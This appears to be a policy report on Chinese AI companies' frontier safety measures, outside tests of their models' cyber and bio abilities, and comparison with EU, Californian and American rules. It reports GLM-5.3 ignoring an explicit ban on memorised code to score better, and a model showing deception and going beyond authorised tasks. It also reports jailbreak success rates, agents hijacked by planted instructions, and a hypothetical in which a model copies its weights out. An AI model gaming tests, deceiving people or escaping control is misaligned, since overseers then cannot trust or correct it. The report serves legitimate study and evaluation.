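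MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will provide them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. Chinese developers have no duty to make such disclosures and rarely do. This one was also good advertising because customers could learn from it how capable M4 is. M4's results are clearer evidence of a risk of misuse than of a loss of control, because an ability to attack doesn't show that the model did so against instructions.

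The restriction to domestic institutions suggests that MiniMax took the draft export controls into account. With 2.7 trillion parameters, M4 is large enough to count as restricted technology under the draft. The company also avoids the draft's two cyber entries, however the ministries define them, by keeping the strongest cyber abilities out of the public version and inside China. This is an inference, as MiniMax has not given the controls as its reason.

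### Tencent

Tencent, which is not one of the six main developers, has gone furthest in documenting frontier risks with its latest release. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards, documents that describe a developer's tests of a model and their results. The main card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations.

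Like Moonshot, Tencent changed its training data. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material, and Tencent says it used defensive security data. Tencent also announced safeguards against biological misuse, which few other Chinese developers mention. About two months earlier, the CAC had drawn attention to the risks of combining AI with biology.

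Tencent then released the weights on 20 November under a licence that lets anyone modify the model, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports. Tencent supplied resources for further training along with the safety card. Such resources are standard for an open model, but they also make it easier for users to train away its refusals.

In its launch announcement, Tencent promotes Hy4 as entering the "next stage" of recursive self-improvement, because the model helped to optimise the software for training smaller models. TC260 and several of China's senior AI scientists fear that self-improvement could cause people to lose control of AI, yet the safeguards Tencent advertises in the announcement are for cyber and biological risks.

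### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's published safety work consists largely of tools. In September 2025 its Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a set of open models that check users' questions and chatbots' answers. The models label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so that a company can decide how strictly to treat controversial text. The categories include violence, self-harm and politically sensitive topics. Alibaba had commercial reasons to build these models, because they help with China's filing requirements as well as with ordinary customer service.

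Thorbecke notes that in late 2026 Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Keeping it closed may well reduce misuse, but the decision is also consistent with what lab leaders told Graylin, that Alibaba closes models for business reasons.

ByteDance has set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Seed, its model research division. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Despite the department's name, its known work is on training data. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team from 2023 and that finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards for it and evaluates its quality.

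So far, the new department looks like a reorganisation of data work under someone with experience of content problems. That would make sense for a company that the CAC had sanctioned over AI labels earlier in the year. Still, good data can make a model safer, and a department at this level could take on frontier risks later.

### Which causes fit

Legal requirements explain the work on content well, but almost none of the frontier measures, which go beyond anything in the filing tests.

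The rules that companies expect better explain their safety work. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the commerce ministry's July talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu covered options as strict as barring public release of their top models. Later that month, Xi Jinping backed open-source AI but also called for new laws and systems to monitor risks. Kendra Schaefer, writing for the Sinica Podcast, took this as a sign that stronger controls on open models might follow. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open models, with stricter treatment of riskier ones.

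A company whose business depends on publishing model weights would want to show that it can do so responsibly before officials decide. This would explain why most of the new measures come from companies with open models, while ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed, has announced the least about frontier risks. It doesn't explain why the measures focus on cyberattacks. Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark in July, but the concerns it addresses are data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

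The focus on cyberattacks fits better with the arrival of powerful American cyber models. Within months of the American restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, Chinese developers found similar abilities in their own models. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of them, and Moonshot defined its limit by comparison with the world's best. Biology has had no comparable shock, and only Tencent has announced much about it.

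Foreign governments are a likelier audience for Chinese developers' safety work than foreign customers are. Graylin and colleagues report that Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to be removed from American restriction lists, so both gain if officials in Washington see them as responsible. Customers may have some influence too. Graylin found that foreign demand had become the main driver of Chinese labs' growth, because people in China pay little for text models, and a bank in Frankfurt may well want a system card before it uses Hy4. But none of these companies is known to have cited customers as a reason for testing for dangerous abilities, and many foreign users choose Chinese models mainly on price.

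Researchers' own concern about AI risks is the hardest cause to observe, but it exists in some companies. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed a July 2025 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that calls for red lines and warns that future AI may deceive people and escape control. Such concern probably affects how seriously a team carries out a test once managers have approved it. It can't easily explain why so many companies acted within the same four months, unless the new cyber results changed the researchers' minds.

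The table gives the most likely cause of each practice. "Stated" means the company or the law gives that reason, and "inferred" means the judgement is based on timing and circumstances.

| Practice | Company | Evidence | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political tuning, keyword filters, labels | All that serve the Chinese public | Filing rules and mandatory labelling standard | State requirement (stated) |
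| CAICT-led commitments | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and others | Signatures; generic follow-through, per Concordia AI | Expected requirements and good relations with CAICT (inferred) |
| Safety evaluation of R1 | DeepSeek | Paper in Nature, 2025 | Peer review (inferred) |
| Work on reward hacking | DeepSeek | R1 paper; coverage by Concordia AI | Better training (stated for R1) |
| Outside test for escape from control | DeepSeek | Thorbecke | Unclear; researchers' concern or expected requirement |
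| Systemic risk policy | DeepSeek | Ma | EU law and planned listing (inferred) |
| Less cyber training data | Moonshot | Company's own comparison, per AsiaOne | Rising cyber abilities (stated) |
| Delayed weights | Zhipu | Company statement on GLM-5.3 | Rising cyber abilities (stated); July talks (inferred) |
| Restricted abilities, disclosure of attack skills | MiniMax | Ma | Draft export controls (inferred) |
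| System card with outside evaluations | Tencent | Thorbecke | Reputation abroad and official signals (inferred) |
| Guardrails, closed top model | Alibaba | Thorbecke | Business (stated by other labs' leaders) |
| Data and safety department | ByteDance | TechNode | Data quality and content compliance (inferred) |

These causes differ in how long their effects are likely to last. A company that does safety work because it expects strict rules may do less of it if the final export catalogue lets it publish almost anything under an automatic licence. But models' cyber abilities will keep growing, and MiniMax has already found that a model can threaten its own developer's systems. That gives companies a selfish reason to keep testing for such abilities, but much less reason to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

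## Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and what do they find?

Developers choose which of their own safety results to publish, so outside tests are better evidence of what their models can do. Chinese government testers have so far looked mostly at content, data leaks and code. Most published tests for severe risks come from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, the Beijing group Concordia AI and foreign governments. These testers have found that the best Chinese models are getting much better at cyberattacks and seldom refuse to attempt one in a test. The testers know far less about the risks of biological weapons and loss of control. Nobody has reported an outside test delaying or changing the release of a Chinese model.

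### The testers and their ties to the state

CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, has tested models since April 2024 and recruits companies through China's AI industry alliance. For 2026, it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards. ChinAI lists tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and security agents. No results from this round are publicly known. The tests are voluntary, so a developer with a worrying model can choose not to take part.

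A second MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, started recruiting companies in July 2026 to help build the ministry's new safety benchmark. Chen reports that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard, GB/T 45654, has the same number of risks and categories, so the centre probably borrowed that list. If it did, the benchmark will measure how easily users can get round a model's refusals, but it would not have to include any questions about pathogens.

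The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose director also leads TC260's AI group, tests for a wider range of severe risks. Concordia AI, which has no official powers, co-wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the laboratory, so the two are likely to agree on what counts as dangerous.

Two members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, do the testing. The association itself is not known to have run any evaluations.

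The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since changed its name, tests Chinese models for the American government. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties are a reason to look closely at its methods, though it has also reported results that favour Chinese models.

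CAISI can download open weights and test them without the developer's help. NIST lists assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, but none of a ByteDance model. Companies that publish their weights therefore get the most outside scrutiny, while ByteDance's closed models get very little.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT's most detailed published results on whether models give dangerous help come from its July 2025 ratings of 15 open coding models. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

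The full results, which CAICT published that November, include these rates, as AI Safety in China reports:

- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- Of the models' outputs, 9.5% could cause real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to get round their safeguards.
- When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

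These are high failure rates for models that anyone can download. They date from mid-2025, though, and CAICT tested no American models, so the figures can't show whether Chinese models were worse than American ones. CAICT also withheld the models' names from most of its results, so a company choosing between a Qwen model and a GLM model could learn that two of the 15 were high-risk but would have trouble finding out how either one performed.

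CAICT's other tests look more like the filing process. CAICT and the fintech company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers, and found that 6% of that reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. It also found that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to manipulate it.

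CAICT noted in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws and values. Its report from that month doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

### Risk zones in Shanghai

In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of 18 Chinese and foreign models against the red and yellow lines in its framework. No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds ways to reduce risks from attackers and from models that get out of control.

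The laboratory's reassuring results on cyberattacks went out of date within a year. In late 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models on PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks. The models completed some simple tasks but did much worse against networks of several machines, and none got past real defensive software. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat. By July 2026, an open Chinese model had completed an attack on a simulated company network, though the network had no active defenders.

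### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It covers models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each kind, a single Risk Index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work.

A simplified version of such an index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of safety tests it fails. An older model with a capability score of 40 that fails 50% of its tests would score 20, while a newer model with a capability score of 80 that fails 30% would score 24. The newer model is rated riskier despite its better safeguards because its capability score doubled while its failure rate fell by less than half.

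This kind of index works best for a model that people can use only through its developer's service. If someone downloads both models and trains the safeguards away, the scores in the example rise to 40 and 80. An index that gives an open model full credit for its refusals therefore understates the danger it poses in the hands of a skilled attacker.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of its first results, covers the year up to late 2025. The highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, which suggests that their developers improved safeguards, at least against some kinds of misuse.

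In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers may find misuse easier to work on because they already train models to refuse requests to meet CAC requirements. Getting a model to behave honestly when it thinks nobody is watching is a different problem, and no Chinese regulator tests whether models do so.

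Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the tests in the new version, but its direction is consistent with other testers' cyber results from that summer. No Chinese rule attaches consequences to crossing Concordia AI's threshold.

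### What CAISI found

CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with American models on 19 benchmarks. According to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models did significantly worse. The largest differences were in safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker planted in their work.

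CAISI also estimates how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ, then fits them to the results so that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On its published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points ahead should have about a 91% chance. CAISI then looks for an American model with a score similar to the Chinese model's and compares their release dates.

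CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, by this method, found it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matches an American model from December 2025 in overall abilities and one from February 2026 in cyber abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

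The best series of cyber results comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets towards a full working attack on each of 41 known flaws in software inside the Chrome browser.

| Published | Tester | Chinese model | American models in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Claude Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
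| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 32%, with a full attack on 0 of 41 flaws | Most capable models: a full attack on 20 of 41 flaws on average |
| October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3: 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. On average K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations, not to well-defended ones.

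GLM-5.3's score was a large increase for one company in two months. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because the two models share a base. A dangerous ability can therefore more than double without a new large training run. This is a problem for any rule that uses the computing power spent on training to decide which models to check.

### Why the same model can get very different scores

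Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse at writing attack code than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In the institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16 and GLM-5.2 scored 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute then found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted work for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings, most of which affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

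The first score alone could have led a tester to call GLM-5.3 harmless. The institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks it, because an attacker can keep changing the settings of an open model. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones.

The corrected scores are fairly consistent with those from Zhipu and CAISI. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu's figure was about 8.7 points and CAISI's was about 9.8, although CAISI took the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute made only one. For GLM-5.2, the institute's 21.0% is almost identical to CAISI's 21.4%.

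Familiarity with the test material could also inflate scores. In October 2026, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly relied on remembered code even when Irregular explicitly banned it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so the problem isn't specific to China. But GLM-5.3's disregard for the ban is a small, measurable example of an agent ignoring a limit to get a better score, one of the behaviours that TC260's framework warns about.

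Developers have rated their own models more favourably than CAISI has. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that V4 was about three to six months behind the leading models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Because the test is private, no developer could have trained on it, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes or bias.

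CAISI's comparison of safeguards is easier to criticise. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that the public gets, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. This is a fair test of what someone can do with downloaded weights, but not a fair comparison of the companies' chatbots, because Zhipu's service may block requests that its bare model answers. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the developers' own services might give different results.

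### Do content controls also stop dangerous help?

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that teaching a model to refuse politically prohibited questions also leads it to refuse to help with a weapon.

R1-0528 is the clearest example of a model that political control evidently didn't make robust to jailbreaks. In December 2025 CAISI described it as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, measured by how often its answers in Chinese matched Communist Party talking points. The same model complied with 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken.

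Political training may not even carry over between languages. In the same December evaluation, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. If training a model to answer questions about Taiwan has so little effect in Spanish, there is no strong reason to expect it to affect answers about malware. The difference could also arise because Chinese-language training data contains more of the Party's positions, in which case safety training had little to do with the result.

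Whether these models refuse a request depends more on how the user words it than on whether it is dangerous. CAISI sent 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even with public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once.

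The filing tests also consist of single questions, so they reward the skill that GLM-5.2 has. Refusing long technical tasks is harder to justify, because a company's security staff need the same help to test their own systems. American developers deal with this partly by limiting who can use their strongest cyber models, but a developer that publishes open weights can't restrict access in this way.

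Safeguards in some Chinese models have improved. None of 31 public methods for hijacking an agent worked on GLM-5.2, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison.

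The lack of evidence matters most in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so confident but wrong answers could make a model look more dangerous than it is. To measure the real danger, testers would have to compare how well people do a laboratory task with and without the model. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for such studies.

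### Has a test ever changed a release?

The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu delayed by two weeks because of its own findings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used the delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, but the evaluation did not stop the release. CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September, about three weeks after the release.

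Government testers were earlier with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The results gave Moonshot little reason to withhold them, since K3 was well behind the best American models, and it released them.

No developer is known to have withdrawn or changed a model because of CAICT's two high-risk ratings in 2025. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

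An outside test can change a release only if it happens before the weights are public. CAICT is well placed to test that early because developers already cooperate with it and want its certificates. To influence releases, it would need to see models beforehand, test them for severe risks and pass the results to a regulator that could delay publication, but CAICT's published 2026 programme includes none of these steps.

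## Are Chinese and Western safety norms converging?

China and the West have come closest on which AI safety risks they name. They also share some tests for those risks, but their laws still require very different things of companies, and their regulators have mostly pursued companies for different failings.

### Western rules in late 2026

The West has no single safety norm. The European Union has a binding law, California has a narrower one, and Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' cooperation. The US federal government has mostly avoided general safety rules, although in June 2026 it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the leading developers' safety work with the government was entirely voluntary (interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue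 After Trump Visit*). President Trump said in November that he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes the heaviest duties. They fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes a model belongs to if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to break their safeguards. They must also reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

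The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer must define levels of risk in advance, decide which it will accept, report to the Commission on each model, and normally bring in independent testers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

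California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unlike China's filing rules, it covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

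The big American developers wrote their own safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe dangerous abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. The companies can weaken these promises. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to hold back training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

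The frameworks can still disrupt a company's release plans. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. The model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

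### The rules side by side

| | China | EU | California | American developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Binding: 31 risks, mostly about content and rights. Voluntary: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control | Mostly biology, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
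| Thresholds | Pass marks for answers and refusals; none for dangerous abilities | 10^25 operations; developer sets risk levels | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Ability levels that the developer defines |
| Who tests | Developer, then officials | Developer and, under the Code, usually outsiders; the Commission may test | Developer, which must disclose any outside role | Developer, sometimes with outsiders |
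| What developers publish | Filing number | Summary of training data; under the Code, safety summaries where needed | Framework, and a report with each new model | Framework and system cards |
| Incident reporting | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Voluntary |
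| Penalties | Warning, correction, suspension of the service | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| Political content | First group of risks in the filing standard | No duty to follow a political line | None | Each company's own policy |

### The risks people name

Chinese and Western lists of severe AI risks have become very similar. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, the EU's Code and SB 53 all include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI is even closer to the EU's Code, since its seven areas cover all four of the Code's risks, except for radiological and nuclear weapons.

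Events contributed to this as much as diplomacy did. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China analyst Lizzi C. Lee describes how opinion in Beijing changed after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected users. Chinese officials first treated the model's reported hacking abilities as hype, or as a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed.

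The lists differ in legal force. A developer selling in Europe has to assess these risks, while one that serves only China can choose whether to follow TC260's list. The policy debates also differ in tone. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), whereas the American debate includes prominent people who doubt that anyone could control a much smarter system.

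### How people test

Chinese and Western testing methods have converged where a computer can score the result. British, American and Japanese government testers have all used the ExploitBench hacking benchmark. Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, has used it too, and its own score for GLM-5.3 was close to the Japanese institute's.

Official Chinese testing has converged much less. The CAC's filing tests still consist mostly of single questions about content. Ten members, including the United States and the EU, set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to work on common evaluations, and China was not among them.

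American testing has become political too. The CAC can hold back a chatbot that departs from the Party's line on Taiwan, while the US government's testers at CAISI count how often a Chinese model repeats that line. A July 2025 order by Trump also requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The two countries' practices are far from equivalent, because an American developer can ignore the order if it gives up federal customers, while a Chinese developer has to comply to reach the public at all. Still, a joint Chinese and American test of "trustworthy" answers would fail at once, though a joint test of whether an agent obeys a shutdown command might work.

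### What companies must do

China and the West regulate different parts of AI safety. A Chinese developer needs approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, which neither the EU nor California requires. The approval process barely covers weapons or loss of control, which are the risks the Western rules address.

The details differ considerably. Suppose, for example, that during a test a model copies its own weights to a server outside the company, and nobody is hurt.

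- Under the EU's Code, the developer has five days to report it.
- Under SB 53, a leak of weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The developer might have to report the case anyway if the model had deceived it to get round its controls, but not if the test was designed to provoke that.
- In China, general rules from November 2025 give most network operators at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, which is faster than either Western deadline. Officials grade incidents by harms such as outages, leaked personal data and financial losses, so an escape that caused none of these might not qualify.

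The same event could therefore reach the authorities in Brussels within a week and never reach those in Sacramento or Beijing.

China's draft export controls and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but for different purposes. SB 53 uses it to determine which developers must publish safety reports, while in China it would help determine which technology needs an export licence. The EU's threshold is lower, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would come under the EU's systemic-risk duties but not SB 53.

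European law is the strongest force for convergence in duties because it binds Chinese companies directly. A developer such as DeepSeek has a reason to comply if it wants European business, even if it disagrees with the rules. DeepSeek's new policy on "systemic risk" may be an early result. The incentive is weaker for a company that publishes its model weights and has little European revenue to lose.

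### What happens to those who don't comply

Chinese regulators have the most practice at enforcement, but all of it concerns content and labels. They have sanctioned two of ByteDance's apps and removed millions of items, and they can suspend a chatbot. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so its willingness to confront a large company over severe risks is still largely untested.

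California's SB 53 works mostly by holding developers to what they have published. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. Chinese developers don't face this legal risk at home because no Chinese law requires them to publish a framework and follow it.

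Developers made the decisions that have delayed models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the nearest Chinese case is Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights. The two sides look alike on this narrow point, because protection against severe risks in both still depends heavily on a company acting against its own commercial interest.

### Consensus, or the same words for different things?

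The case for convergence began with the safety commitments that Chinese developers signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw in them "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. The China Media Project quotes him, along with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

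The table's row on risks supports Singer and Clark, but the rows on thresholds and publication don't if one compares binding rules. Singer's claim was about developers, though, and the best evidence for it came after the pledge. In late 2026 Tencent published outside evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek adopted stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. American companies had meanwhile loosened some of their promises, which accounts for some of the convergence. Moonshot's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier" of cyber capability and OpenAI's clause about rivals both make a company's caution depend on what its competitors do.

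Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied to Singer that the Party's political goals make the underlying concept of safety different. Colville's strongest evidence is that many of the companies that signed the pledge also had input into the filing standard, which includes rules on core socialist values. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Matt Sheehan also had input into the standard. These companies' and scientists' idea of "safety" presumably included what they had helped to write into it.

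The table supports Colville on political content, where the columns have almost nothing in common. The Chinese worry about weapons or runaway agents may still be sincere, since a government can censor answers about Taiwan and also fear a cyberattack on its power grid. The harder part of Colville's argument is that some Western researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information as a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, something China counts as a safety measure is itself a danger, and negotiating over wording won't resolve the disagreement. Western law mostly avoids the issue, since neither SB 53 nor the Code's four risks include AI-assisted political control as such, although the Code's manipulation risk comes close.

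Other Chinese experts emphasize development. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But Cai warns that security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. For similar reasons, the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin want targeted rules before a comprehensive law.

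Putting development first explains why China imposes so few duties on developers concerning severe risks. It can't explain why the state imposes heavy duties on content, which take developers time and money. The US federal government also puts development first. The NDRC could make the same objections to regulation that Trump does, and on this point the federal government is closer to China than to the EU.

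### Shared science and standards

The International AI Safety Report is the least political channel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about a hundred experts who summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it fails. The report's advisers include Chinese scientists. AI Safety in China notes that an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited the report in May 2026 to argue that managing AI risk had become a global issue. Such a report can influence norms by giving officials evidence that no rival government wrote. However, it has no power over rules, and Time reports that the US government declined to back the 2026 edition.

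International standards have more influence within companies. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general areas such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and "poisoning", the corruption of a model's training data. The total shows that China has influence in standards bodies, but it provides little evidence about convergence on severe risks, because none of the topics that officials listed is a dangerous AI capability.

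International standards can become domestic practice. In 2024, China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage AI, as a recommended national standard. Companies in Hangzhou and Munich can now follow the same text, but both could meet the standard without checking whether their models can help someone develop a pathogen. A shared standard for that check would do more for safety than additional standards on smart cities.

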